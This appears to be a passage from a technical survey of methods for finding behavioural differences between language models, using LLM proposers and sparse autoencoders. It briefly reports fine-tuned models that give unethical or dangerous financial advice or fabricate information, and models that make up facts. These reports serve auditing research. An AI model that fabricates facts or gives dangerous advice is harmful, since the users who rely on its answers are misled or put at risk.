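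About 3,000 prompts would raise the chance of collecting at least one such answer to 95%. But a method won't necessarily report an answer just because it is in the collection. Jiang and colleagues consider a latent only if its frequency differs by more than 0.03 between the collections. In 1,000 prompts, that means about 30 more cases on one side than on the other, whereas the expected number here is one.

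Adding prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the threshold applies to the difference in frequency, which stays the same. With 100,000 prompts there would be about 100 dangerous answers, which is plenty of evidence, but the difference would still be 0.001. For rare latents, the threshold is also stricter than it needs to be to guard against chance differences. If a latent is active in 15 texts of one collection and in none of an equally large other one, the probability that all 15 would fall in that collection by chance is 1 in 32,768. But if each collection has a thousand texts, the difference in frequency is only 0.015, so the method drops the latent.

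Changing the prompts does help. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of the set, and dangerous answers occur only on those questions, in 5% of the answers. A thousand medical questions would then produce about 50 cases, enough to exceed the threshold. Contexts help in the same way, but less. A language model that reads 20 answers from the medical context has only a 64% chance of seeing a dangerous one, and it might well ignore a single case.

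Real examples come close to these limits. Kempf and colleagues' most direct hypothesis about the Qwen model with risky financial training was that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This applied to 17 of 500 held-out prompts (3.4%). They also studied a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption, and it appeared in fewer than 7% of the answers to those, or about four at most. Agents that write their own prompts, such as those Google DeepMind has built, are one response to this problem.

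### Setting texts aside by prompt

Before proposing any hypotheses, researchers have to split the texts into a construction set for forming them and held-out texts for testing them. Kempf and colleagues use 1,000 prompts for construction and another 500 for testing.

How to split the data is less obvious when each prompt has many answers. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues sampled between 20 and 100 answers to each from both models. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Suppose one model tends to mention digestion in reply and the other doesn't. If the answers were divided at random, both the construction set and the test set would almost certainly contain answers to this question. Information from the construction set would then also be present in the test set, which is called leakage. A hypothesis about digestion formed on the construction set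 would succeed on the test set, although it describes the models' behaviour on a single question.

Pope and colleagues split the prompts, rather than the answers, into one set for forming hypotheses and another for testing them. All answers to a question, from both models, therefore stay in the same set, and a hypothesis passes only if it also holds for questions that weren't used to form it.

Splitting by prompt doesn't remove all leakage, because two prompts can be nearly the same. WildChat includes two requests for a Morocco travel guide, one about staying safe and one about what to pack, with almost identical instructions on style. If the two end up in different sets, the test is easier than it looks. Holding out a whole context is stricter, and Pope and colleagues' test on other contexts comes close. For a training dataset, the corresponding unit is the document or website, since passages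 from one article resemble each other much as answers to one question do.

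## Proposing differences with a language model

Once the held-out prompts are set aside, the simplest way to find differences is to paste both collections into one prompt and ask a language model how they differ. In 2022 this was possible only for small collections, because GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models accept far more text but can still miss patterns that occur in only a few of the texts. Most methods therefore give the model a small part of the text at a time, and they differ in how they choose the parts and combine the results.

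### Five texts from each side

The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues had two parts, a proposer and a verifier. The proposer was GPT-3, prompted with five texts from each collection and the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion would be that the sentences in group 1 are more positive while those in group 0 are ungrammatical, which makes two claims, one of them about the wrong group. The system therefore banned words such as "group" and cut off the completion at the first comma or full stop, leaving one short claim that could be true or false of a single text.

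Five texts are a very small sample. Suppose 5% of the texts in A have some property and none in B do. The chance that five random texts from A include at least two with the property, the minimum for a visible pattern, is 2.3%. To compensate, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the collections and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently, so that the prompt contained typical examples. They also used 30 different sets of samples and took two completions for each, for 60 candidates in total.

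The verifier, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model called UnifiedQA, then ranked the candidates using far more text than fits in one prompt. For each candidate, it compared 400 random pairs made up of one text from each collection. The system kept the five candidates that best separated the two collections.

Neither model had any training for this task, and no suitable data existed, so Zhong and colleagues created some, starting with the hypotheses. They wrote ten and had GPT-3 extend the list to 302, ranging from "loves school" to "is written in first person". GPT-3 then wrote texts that fit each hypothesis, and crowdworkers removed the ones that didn't fit. Texts written for other hypotheses served as counterexamples, except for properties such as the past tense, which many random texts have. For those, the researchers added contrasting hypotheses such as "uses future tense"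 and used the texts written for them as counterexamples. They then fine-tuned the proposer to output a hypothesis when given five texts that fit it and five that didn't.

The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what set one class apart. Without knowing which system had produced which descriptions, the researchers compared each system's five best with the human ones.

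| System | Datasets with a matching description |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no fine-tuning, no verifier | 7% |
| The same model with the verifier | 31% |
| The same model with fine-tuning and the verifier | 61% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuning and the verifier | 76% |

These figures include near misses, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". Without them, the best system's score falls to 57%. A control that could only output hypotheses from the training list reached 19%, so the fine-tuned proposer wasn't just repeating memorised hypotheses. The verifier helped a lot even without fine-tuning, because many of GPT-3's 60 guesses were bad and a few were good.

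Human descriptions are an imperfect standard, too. Researchers had used one of the 54 datasets to test whether models could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences did come from these sources.

### Adding the user's goal

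In 2023, Zhong and colleagues added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt to make the hypotheses more relevant, and built two sets of problems to measure the effect.

SynD5 contains 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each, the two collections differ in two ways. For example, A might contain English texts, mostly about sports, and B French texts, mostly about art, and the goal might be to find only the difference in topic. Every text fits the difference in language, while 60% to 100% fit the difference in topic, so the wrong answer is easier to find. With GPT-4 as the proposer and another model selecting the best candidate, adding the goal raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 27%.

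The 15% is a smaller failure than it looks, because a system without the goal has no information that would rule out "is in English" as an answer. The 27% is a clearer failure, and the selection rule may be part of the reason. The rule chose the candidate with the highest validity, so a single candidate that described the language would usually beat every candidate about the topic.

OpenD5 is the set of 675 real problems, with 4.4 million texts and no known answers. Three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses for relevance without knowing which ones came from prompts that included the goal. They judged 79% of the hypotheses from those prompts to be directly relevant, compared with 52% of the others. One of the more useful results was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The system also repeated itself,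 producing one hypothesis about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff from the same set of airline reviews.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, since their models are several generations old and neither was built to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Later methods still use one step to propose differences freely and another to check them.

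### Comparing answers in pairs

When two models have answered the same prompts, a language model can compare the two answers to each prompt directly. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this idea. It defines a "vibe" as an axis on which two answers can differ, with a description of each end, such as "formal" and "friendly".

GPT-4o receives five prompts at a time, with both models' answers, and lists five to ten axes on which the answers differ. After 20 prompts, the system merges the lists and keeps the axes that come up most often. Two cheaper models then judge further pairs of answers on each axis. The system drops an axis if the judges agree too little or if the two models being compared barely differ on it.

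Next, a simple classifier uses the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which answer. The axes found so far don't explain the pairs it gets wrong, so GPT-4o looks in those pairs for new axes. In practice, new axes stop helping much after three to five rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues tested the system by comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The ten best axes predicted which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer the user preferred with 61% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50% on both. Some of the differences were that Llama's answers were funnier, used more bold and italic text, and commented less on ethics.

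For comparison, Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4o write a generic list of ten axes, such as humour and conciseness. That list predicted the model with 72% accuracy and the user's preference with 61%. The discovered axes were better at separating the models but no better at predicting what users liked. After a single round, the discovered axes predicted the model with only 69% accuracy, so their advantage came from returning to the misclassified pairs in later rounds.

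A second test checked VibeCheck against ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones, taken from an earlier study in which 200 people compared the two. VibeCheck found most of them, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that people stray from the question more. An invented fact is hard to detect from a pair of answers alone, because the proposer has to know that it is false. This may be less of a problem with newer models. When Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice with the original, one resulting hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model fabricates information.

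### Extracting, clustering and summarising

VibeCheck's proposer reads only 20 prompts per round. Kempf and colleagues instead compare the answers to all 1,000 prompts in the construction set, then group the results. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one prompt with both answers and lists the differences between the answers. Each entry names the model that shows the property more strongly.
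2. The pipeline replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in every entry with the same placeholder, and stores the original names separately.
3. An embedding model turns each entry into a dense embedding. Two standard techniques, PCA and UMAP, then shorten the embedding to 128 numbers and finally to 30, because it is hard to find dense groups of points in a space with very many dimensions.
4. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for such dense groups. It determines the number of clusters itself and can leave isolated entries out.
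5. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the entries in each cluster and writes one short hypothesis that covers their common theme.
6. The pipeline looks up the stored names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the entries named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of the entries, the pipeline drops the cluster.

An LLM judge then checks the surviving hypotheses on the same 1,000 prompts and removes those that point the wrong way.

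### One difference from start to finish

Suppose one of the prompts asks how long to boil an egg. Model A answers that a soft-boiled egg takes six minutes. Model B gives the same time, assuming a large egg straight from the fridge, and adds a tip about peeling. Gemini might list three differences: Model B states its assumptions, Model B gives an extra tip, and Model A is more concise.

Masking removes the model's name from the entry about stating assumptions, leaving only that a model states the assumptions behind its answer. Another entry, from a prompt asking how much paint a bedroom needs, is that Model B specifies the room size it assumed. A third, from a question about a travel budget, is that Model A makes its assumptions explicit. Without the names, the three entries have similar meanings, so their embeddings are close together and HDBSCAN puts them in the same cluster, along with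 117 others.

Gemini reads the 120 entries and summarises them as "States the assumptions behind an answer". The stored names show that 93 entries were about Model B and 27 about Model A. Model B's share is 77.5%, which is above the threshold, so the hypothesis is that Model B states the assumptions behind its answers more than Model A does. If the split had been 70 to 50, Model B's share would have been 58% and the pipeline would have dropped the cluster.

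The example also shows why masking matters. With the names left in, the 27 entries about Model A might have formed their own cluster. The entries within each cluster would then all name one model, and the pipeline would output two contradictory hypotheses.

Masking may cause another problem when the same difference can be described in opposite ways. On the egg question, the entry was that Model A is more concise. On another prompt, Gemini might express the same difference by listing Model B as more detailed. Both entries are about length, so they could easily end up in the same cluster, but one counts towards Model A and the other towards Model B. If both wordings were equally common, the counts would be nearly even and would hide a real difference. This doesn't always happen, since Kempf and colleagues' pipeline did find that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives much shorter answers.

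The 65% rule is also a weak filter for small clusters. If the two models didn't differ, each entry would be equally likely to name either one. A cluster of ten entries would still pass 34% of the time, because seven out of ten is enough. A cluster of 100 would pass only about 0.35% of the time. The 93 and 27 in the example count the entries Gemini listed, so finding out how many answers state their assumptions requires a separate check.

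### One hypothesis per context

Pope and colleagues group the prompts into contexts before comparing the models, so they don't need to cluster the differences. GPT-5 then writes one hypothesis of at most 100 words for each context, based on about 20 answers per model.

They tested this in their experiment with the 36 personas. The contexts were about personas other than the one the model had adopted, so the prompts didn't ask directly about the behaviour in question. In every run, at least one context produced a hypothesis that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the contexts did. The other hypotheses typically described related but vaguer traits, and on average they separated the two models a little less well, scoring 0.90 against 0.96 for the matching ones, where 0.5 is chance. However, telling a model to adopt a persona changes its answers a lot, so these figures are weak evidence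 about subtle differences.

The hypotheses tend to be long and contain several claims. For example, one hypothesis about the model trained on another model's reasoning was that it reasons step by step, states its ethical limits and emphasises transparency, while the original digresses, makes sweeping or contradictory claims and sometimes endorses problematic statements. A judge can use any of these traits to guess which model wrote an answer, so the hypothesis can pass the test even if some of its claims are false. The 2022 system avoided this by ending each hypothesis at the first comma.

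Pope and colleagues have a language model group the passing hypotheses into simpler themes, which are much easier to read. But nobody has tested the themes, and Pope and colleagues leave that for future work.

Because each context gets its own hypothesis, the same difference can turn up many times. An optional setting reduces this repetition. After every ten hypotheses that pass a preliminary test, a language model summarises the themes so far, and later prompts include an instruction to propose something else. This helps to find less obvious differences, but it loses good evidence that a difference is general, such as 40 contexts independently producing the same hypothesis.

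### How summaries blur a distinctive trait

Jiang and colleagues built two language-model methods to compare with their SAE method. Both start by listing the differences between answers to the same prompt. One then summarises the lists for 100 prompts at a time and turns the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The other groups the differences into ten clusters with k-means and labels each cluster from the five differences nearest its centre.

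For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the summarising method produced a less distinctive hypothesis than the clustering method. The clustering method's hypothesis was about using tables to organise information, which the judge found in GPT-OSS's answers 34.6 percentage points more often than in those of any other model. The summarising method's hypothesis combined tables with numbered sections and clear headings, and the gap was only 7.7 points. This is probably because the other models also use headings and numbered sections, so the broader description fits many of their answers too.

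Clustering can also make the description of a trait less precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of opening with phrases like "Of course!" became "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks". That description had a gap of 13.1 points, compared with 50.9 for the SAE method's more exact one.

Clustering can also lose the condition under which a trait appears. It produced one hypothesis that GPT-OSS's answers are exceptionally detailed and another that they are more concise and less helpful. The summarising method's hypothesis, that GPT-OSS is often very brief when it refuses a request, explains the apparent contradiction.

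Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem is compression: it is hard to describe many differences in one short sentence and still pick out what is special about one model. A long hypothesis full of general adjectives, with only a small verified difference, is a sign of this problem. It is then worth going back to the individual entries or testing each part of the hypothesis separately.

### What gets lost in batches

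Summarising in batches also makes rare traits easy to miss. If a trait appears in 2% of one model's answers, each batch of 100 prompts will contain about two cases, and a summary of the batch's main patterns may well omit them. If all ten summaries omit them, the final step never receives the trait, despite about 20 cases in total. Clustering handles rare traits better because it pools the entries from all the prompts before summarising, so 20 similar entries may form their own cluster.

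A larger context window doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a related task, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to find unexpected combinations of properties in a collection of 1,000 texts. They had added ten texts with such combinations, including Croatian texts full of emojis. All 1,000 texts fit in the model's context window, but when the researchers shuffled the collection ten times, the model found the combinations only in some orders. This happened even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so chance should play almost no part.

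Comparing one pair of answers at a time removes most of this dependence on order, since the other texts aren't in the prompt. The order of the two answers and the order of the entries in the summarising step can still matter.

### The wording of the request

The effect of the user's goal on relevance shows that a prompt's wording can strongly steer a proposer. This is useful when intended, but every prompt steers to some degree, and readers of the final list rarely see the prompt. For example, Pope and colleagues tell GPT-5 to focus on the content and meaning of the answers more than on style or formatting. That makes sense in a search for changes in values or knowledge, but a proposer given the same prompt might well have missed the Gemini preview's tendency to use tables.

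Small details in the instructions can make a strong difference look fairly weak. When Jiang and colleagues compare one model with nine others, they ask a language model for properties that the target's answer has and none of the other answers have. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of the target's answers and in 10% of each other model's, independently of one another. The chance that all nine other answers lack it is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the habit would qualify on only about 23% of the prompts. This may partly explain why these methods did worse when there were many models to compare.

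Dunlap and colleagues warn that if one model is much more accurate than the other, the proposed traits may be mostly about accuracy and miss other differences. They also report that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits. One precaution is to run the proposer several times, reordering the texts and rewording the request each time, and see which hypotheses recur. A hypothesis that appears in only one run may still be true, since absence from a list is only weak evidence against it.

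### Paying again for each comparison

Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per hypothesis, including the tests, or roughly $18 per modified model for the 200 hypotheses from their three prompt sets.

The cost grows quickly with the number of models, because a list of differences between A and B can't be used to compare A with C. Ten models form 45 pairs. With 1,000 prompts, comparing every pair takes 45,000 calls to a language model just to list the differences, and the language model processes each answer nine times. An eleventh model would add another 10,000 calls. An SAE needs to process each answer only once, and anyone can then reuse the stored latents in any comparison. This is a large part of why Jiang and colleagues found their method cheaper.

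## Proposing differences with a sparse autoencoder

A language model that compares answers has to come up with each difference as it reads, whereas an SAE's latents provide a ready-made list of possible differences. Most of the work is then counting how often each one occurs in each set of texts. Jiang and colleagues use a language model only at the end, to describe the latents with the largest differences.

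### Counting latents

Jiang and colleagues first pass every text in both collections through the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE converts the model's internal state for each token, taken at layer 50 of 80, into values for 65,536 latents, about 121 of which are active on an average token. The service that ran the SAE accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they studied only shorter texts.

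Like Kempf and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues then keep only a latent's largest value in each text, a step called maximum pooling, and binarise it by marking the latent as present if that value is above zero. Each text becomes a list of 65,536 yes-or-no entries. The latent frequency f is the share of texts in a collection with a "yes" for latent i, and the difference between the collections is

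$$d_i = f_i(A)-f_i(B)$$

Suppose A and B each contain 1,000 answers, and a latent is active in 460 answers in A and 120 in B. Its frequencies are 0.46 and 0.12, so d is +0.34. The method keeps up to 200 latents with a difference above 0.03, taking the largest differences first.

A threshold of 0.03 is low for a latent that is active in about half of all texts. If the collections didn't differ and the texts were independent samples, A would still be ahead by more than 0.03 about 9% of the time. The limit of 200 helps because latents with large differences are selected first.

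To find what is distinctive about one model among many, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency found in any of the other collections:

$$d_i = f_i(A)-\max_j f_i(B_j)$$

If the latent in the example had a frequency of 0.41 in one of the nine comparison collections, its difference would fall from 0.34 to 0.05, however rare it was in the other eight. This calculation therefore hides habits that a model shares with a closely related model. For example, when the target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the nine other models included GPT-5, so a habit equally common in both would have scored zero or less.

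Subtracting frequencies is still less strict than asking a language model, prompt by prompt, which traits appear only in the target model's answer. A trait found in 60% of the target's answers and 10% of every other model's would usually fail that test, but its difference in frequency is 0.50.

### From 200 latents to ten hypotheses

Most of the latents already have labels from Goodfire, but Jiang and colleagues write new ones for those they keep. A language model again compares ten examples where the latent is active with ten where it isn't, this time from the texts under study, with the active tokens marked. The model is also instructed to consider the words before the marked tokens, because Llama processes text from left to right. A latent for apologies might therefore be active only on the full stop that ends the apology, and a label based on that token alone would be about punctuation.

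Many of the 200 labels overlap, so a final call to a language model merges them into at most ten hypotheses. For each latent, the model receives a short description, the difference in frequency, one text with the latent active, and one without. It has to keep the hypotheses distinct and ignore any latent whose description doesn't fit the marked tokens.

Suppose the latent with the difference of 0.34 is about closing offers of help, another at 0.29 is about the phrase "let me know", and a third at 0.21 is about questions in the last sentence. The model might merge them into the hypothesis "ends by offering further help". Each hypothesis lists its latents by number, so a reader can go back to the texts, and gives the largest difference among them, here 0.34. That figure is based on how often a latent was active, which may not match how often the hypothesis is true, so an LLM judge has to measure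 the latter separately.

The amount of text the language model reads depends on how many latents the method keeps, and hardly at all on the size of the collections. The language model also has a narrower task than in the summarising and clustering methods. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the SAE can express fewer hypotheses, but fixed properties are much easier to add up across thousands of answers than free-form descriptions.

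### What a yes or no leaves out

Maximum pooling discards how many times a property occurs in an answer. If both models use bullet points in every answer, but one writes twenty and the other three, a latent for bullet points has a frequency of 1 for both models and a difference of zero. Binarising then discards strength, so a latent counts the same whether it is barely active on a polite answer or strongly active on a gushing one. Pooling also discards where in the answer the property occurs, unless the SAE has separate latents for, say, opening and closing apologies.

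The maximum is better than the average at preserving things that happen once. If a latent has a value of 8 on one token out of 400 and 0 on the rest, its average is only 0.02, so one sarcastic remark in a long answer would barely change the average.

The rule for counting a latent as present in a text also matters. In their appendix, Jiang and colleagues require at least one active token, but in the main text they require more than one. If a latent is active by mistake on one token in a thousand, a text of 400 tokens has a 33% chance of containing one or more such tokens but only a 6% chance of containing two or more. The stricter rule would therefore remove many false positives, but also real properties that occupy only one token.

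Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model's behaviour changed while it learned to play the board game Diplomacy. They looked for latents whose activity rose or fell during training, and compared four ways to summarise each latent over a game: present or absent, maximum, mean and sum. The sum, combined with a rank correlation, gave the largest share of hypotheses that held up, but the measures tended to find different latents, so the researchers kept all four. A sum counts repetition, but it also grows with the length of the text, which would be a problem when one model writes more than the other.

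### When the label is wrong

Labels are the weakest part of the procedure. Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on known differences, using Goodfire's original labels. When GPT-4o had rewritten answers in a casual tone, a leading latent was correctly labeled as casual slang. But for the "organized" tone, the label was "Q/A transition points in educational content", and for the "imaginative" tone, it was about groups of people gathering to share stories, often in mysterious settings.

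The latents may be fine in such cases. An organized answer has clear transitions between its parts, and a latent for such transitions may have been active mostly on lessons and quizzes in the texts that Goodfire used for labeling. The label would then describe that kind of text instead of the transitions.

A wrong label can hide a real difference. If a judge looks for question-and-answer transitions in educational content, it will probably find few of them in either collection and reject the hypothesis, even though the latent correctly detected the change of tone. Someone who notices the problem can relabel the latent and test again, since the latent and the texts are still available.

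Relabeling latents from the texts under study helps. In a comparison of successive OpenAI models, one latent was originally labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". The new label, written from the models' answers, was about describing objects and settings as if they were alive. In search experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that relabeling every latent improved results most on collections similar to the texts used for relabeling.

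Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, worked out how good a label has to be. Let Z be 1 when a latent is active in a text, and let Ẑ be 1 when the label is true of the text. Let Y be the outcome of interest, which for a data diff is 1 if the text comes from A and 0 if it comes from B. The separation score measures how informative the latent is about the outcome:

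$$S(Z)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

The label has its own score, S(Ẑ), and the two cannot be far apart if the label fits the latent well:

$$|S(\hat{Z})-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts matching the label in which the latent is active. Recall is the share of texts in which the latent is active that match the label.

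In the earlier example, the latent is active in 580 of the 2,000 answers, and 79% of those come from A. Of the other 1,420 answers, 38% come from A, so the latent's score is 0.41. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.71, or 0.14, and the label's score must be at least 0.27. If they are both 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.56, which is more than the latent's score, so the label might be unrelated to which collection a text came from.

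Researchers can measure how well a label fits its latent before they test any hypothesis. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the usual method is to give a language model only the label, have it predict which tokens of a new text will activate the latent, and correlate the predictions with the real activations. A vague label can still score well. "Polite text", for example, might predict one latent fairly well but fit a hundred others equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore count a label as well supported only if it also passes tests on texts that nearly fit it and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

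Jiang and colleagues tested whether labels fit better with a larger reader model. They took SAEs for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, sampled 100 fairly common latents, relabeled them, and had a judge decide which texts matched each label. The labels fitted the larger model's latents better on GPT-5's chat answers, which resemble the SAEs' training data, but model size made little difference on biology abstracts or the Pile. So a larger reader model may not be worth the extra compute for text unlike the SAEs' training data.

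### Grouping latents with Meta-Autointerp

A correct label can be useless on its own. In a game about rival empires, for example, it is unsurprising that a latent for the word "empire" became more active during training. Yan and colleagues found that three other latents on related themes, such as royal titles, also became more active. Together, the four latents showed that the model had begun to speak in the style of Napoleon.

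They call their method for finding such groups Meta-Autointerp, after "autointerp", the common name for labelling latents with a language model. A language model labels each latent and rates it from 1 to 5 on three scales: how consistent the active tokens are, how consistent their contexts are, and how much the latent helps explain the model's behaviour. The method drops latents that score below 3 on the last scale. A language model then groups the remaining latents that are active in similar contexts and reflect similar behaviour.

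To test the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed an LLM judge an excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved the judge's accuracy for 26 of 29 grouped hypotheses (90%), compared with 9 of 20 from single latents (45%) and 3 of 14 from a language model that had read summaries of the games (21%).

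The test somewhat favors the SAE, because one of the two excerpts came from a passage where the latent was active, and because the summaries described strategy over whole games, which a 250-token excerpt can rarely show. The comparison between single and grouped latents is fairer, and its result held when Yan and colleagues varied the method. Filtering single latents by their ratings helped, but not as much as grouping. Grouping worked about as well without the filter as with it.

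The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the judge. Three developers of the Diplomacy system rated 85% of the grouped hypotheses as helpful, compared with 63% of those from single latents. In a separate study, 32 volunteers did the early-or-late task, and only 7 of 12 grouped hypotheses improved their accuracy. A hypothesis about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Each hypothesis received only around 15 responses, so the individual figures are very uncertain, but the results suggest that a hypothesis can seem helpful to experts and still mislead people who try to use it.

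Jiang and colleagues' merging step does something similar. In both versions, a group's frequency can't be calculated from the frequencies of its latents alone, because the latents may overlap. Four latents that are each active in 10% of texts could together cover anything from 10% to 40% of them, but it is easy to count the texts in which at least one is active. Grouping can also bring back the problem of vague summaries, if the shared description is so broad that it fits the other collection too.

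### Autoencoders trained on other data

HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, turns each text into one dense embedding of 1,536 numbers, so it doesn't need to pool a reader model's states across tokens. It trains the SAE on embeddings from the dataset under study, so the latents suit that dataset. However, the SAE inherits the embedding's tendency to represent topic more than style.

HypotheSAEs also selects latents differently. It fits a regression that predicts the outcome from all the latents at once, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. If two latents are active on nearly the same texts, the regression tends to keep only one of them, whereas ranking by frequency would keep both. Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines and clicks, restaurant reviews and ratings, and speeches in the US Congress by party. The comparison of speeches is an ordinary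 data diff, and one of its hypotheses was that Democrats more often criticise tax breaks for the wealthy. Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, against at most 24 for the other methods they tried.

Any statistical model can select the latents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that accounts for other variables the researcher names. If topic is one of them, a latent for hedging has to help predict which collection a text came from beyond what its topic already explains. That would help with the scientific abstracts that seemed to hedge less only because fewer were about medicine.

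Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compare how well two models predict existing text. For each word, they join its 768-number contextual embedding to the two probabilities that the models gave the word. Two numbers out of 770 would hardly affect the SAE's training, so they scale up the probabilities to make up 70% of the input's size. They then keep the latents whose most typical words were given clearly different probabilities by the two models. A language model labels each latent and checks the label in a second round, but Tjuatja and Neubig still had to rewrite some labels by hand.

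This can reveal strengths that don't show up in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse overall than the original at predicting ordinary text, but it did better on 17 of the 26 latents that separated the two. For example, it was better at predicting conversational phrases. Some of these differences also appear in what models write. Tjuatja and Neubig derived eight predictions about which of two other models would use a given word or symbol more, and six held up in the models' freely generated text.

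BehaviorBox needs the probabilities that each model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. It also needs a new SAE for every pair of models, so it loses the advantage of processing each text once and reusing the latents.

The same approach works for pictures. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE to image embeddings and names each latent by finding the closest of 20,000 common English words. It compares the whole distribution of each latent's strength in the two collections instead of binarising it. In one type of test, both collections contained photos of dogs, but only one included some dogs with surfboards, and only the other included some with motorcycles. These distinctive photos sometimes made up just 5% of the total. On average, the latents came closer to the right answer than an older method that captions a random sample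 of images, and their accuracy didn't fall as the distinctive photos became rarer.

### Absorption and splitting

Researchers have several objections to SAEs in general, which matter for data diffing mainly through their effect on the list of hypotheses. Missing hypotheses are worse than false ones, because an LLM judge can reject a false hypothesis by reading the texts but only checks the hypotheses it is given.

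Absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a general one, can cause both. Suppose an SAE has one latent for offers of help and another for offers to write code, and the general latent is inactive whenever the offer is about code:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that offer help | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that offer to write code | 20% | 0% |
| General latent active | 30% | 50% |
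| Code latent active | 20% | 0% |

The general latent has a difference of −0.20, which suggests that B offers help more often. The judge would find offers in half the answers on both sides and reject the hypothesis. Suppose instead that B offers help in only 30% of its answers, again never with code. The general latent is active in 30% of both collections, so it drops out of the list, and the judge never tests a true difference of 20 points. The code latent still has a difference of 0.20, so the diff would contain a narrower hypothesis than it should.

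Splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one, is a related problem that grows with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three shapes in three colours. A small SAE might learn one latent for each colour and one for each shape, while a large one learns nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square". The larger set satisfies the sparsity penalty better because each coloured shape needs only one active latent instead of two. But if A mentions blue shapes 9 percentage points more often than B, split equally among squares, circles and triangles, each of the three blue latents has a difference of 0.03. The method keeps only latents with a difference above 0.03, so it would drop all three.

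A smaller dictionary isn't a solution, because it leaves things out. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 and added latents from larger ones to smaller ones. Some duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented, but others improved its reconstruction, so they must have contained information it lacked. They also trained an SAE on the latents of another SAE, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that making SAEs larger probably won't produce a single correct dictionary, and suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

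Whether a latent is a basic unit matters less for data diffing than for research that treats latents as the true parts of a model's computation. A hypothesis only has to be true of the texts, whether or not "blue square" is a basic unit. The same applies to the objection that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different latents. If only one SAE has a latent for sarcastic agreement, the judge can still confirm that one model agrees sarcastically more often, but someone using the other SAE might never have thought of that hypothesis. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that finding the same latent across training runs doesn't prove that its label is right.

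### What the SAE never learned

An SAE can only learn latents for things that occur in its training data, and it may learn none for rare things. Goodfire trained its SAE on chatbot conversations, so it suits comparisons of chatbots but perhaps not of legal contracts or medical notes. Goodfire also appears to have removed harmful features, which leaves another gap in what the SAE can detect. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training an SAE on more specialised text helps it capture rare concepts, so a hospital or a court could in principle train its own.

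Jiang and colleagues found such gaps when they repeated their tests with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller Google model. The SAEs had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Both recovered some of the known differences in tone and film genre, but clearly fewer than the Llama SAE, and the larger did better than the smaller. In the search for unusual combinations of properties, where the researchers had hidden Croatian texts full of emojis, the smaller SAE found none. It had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

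The Gemma and Llama SAEs differ in several ways, including the size of the reader model and whether it had any chatbot training. The number of latents seems to matter more than the size of the model. When Jiang and colleagues used the SAEs to search for texts, adding latents helped more than adding parameters, and SAEs with 16,000 latents performed about equally well on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma.

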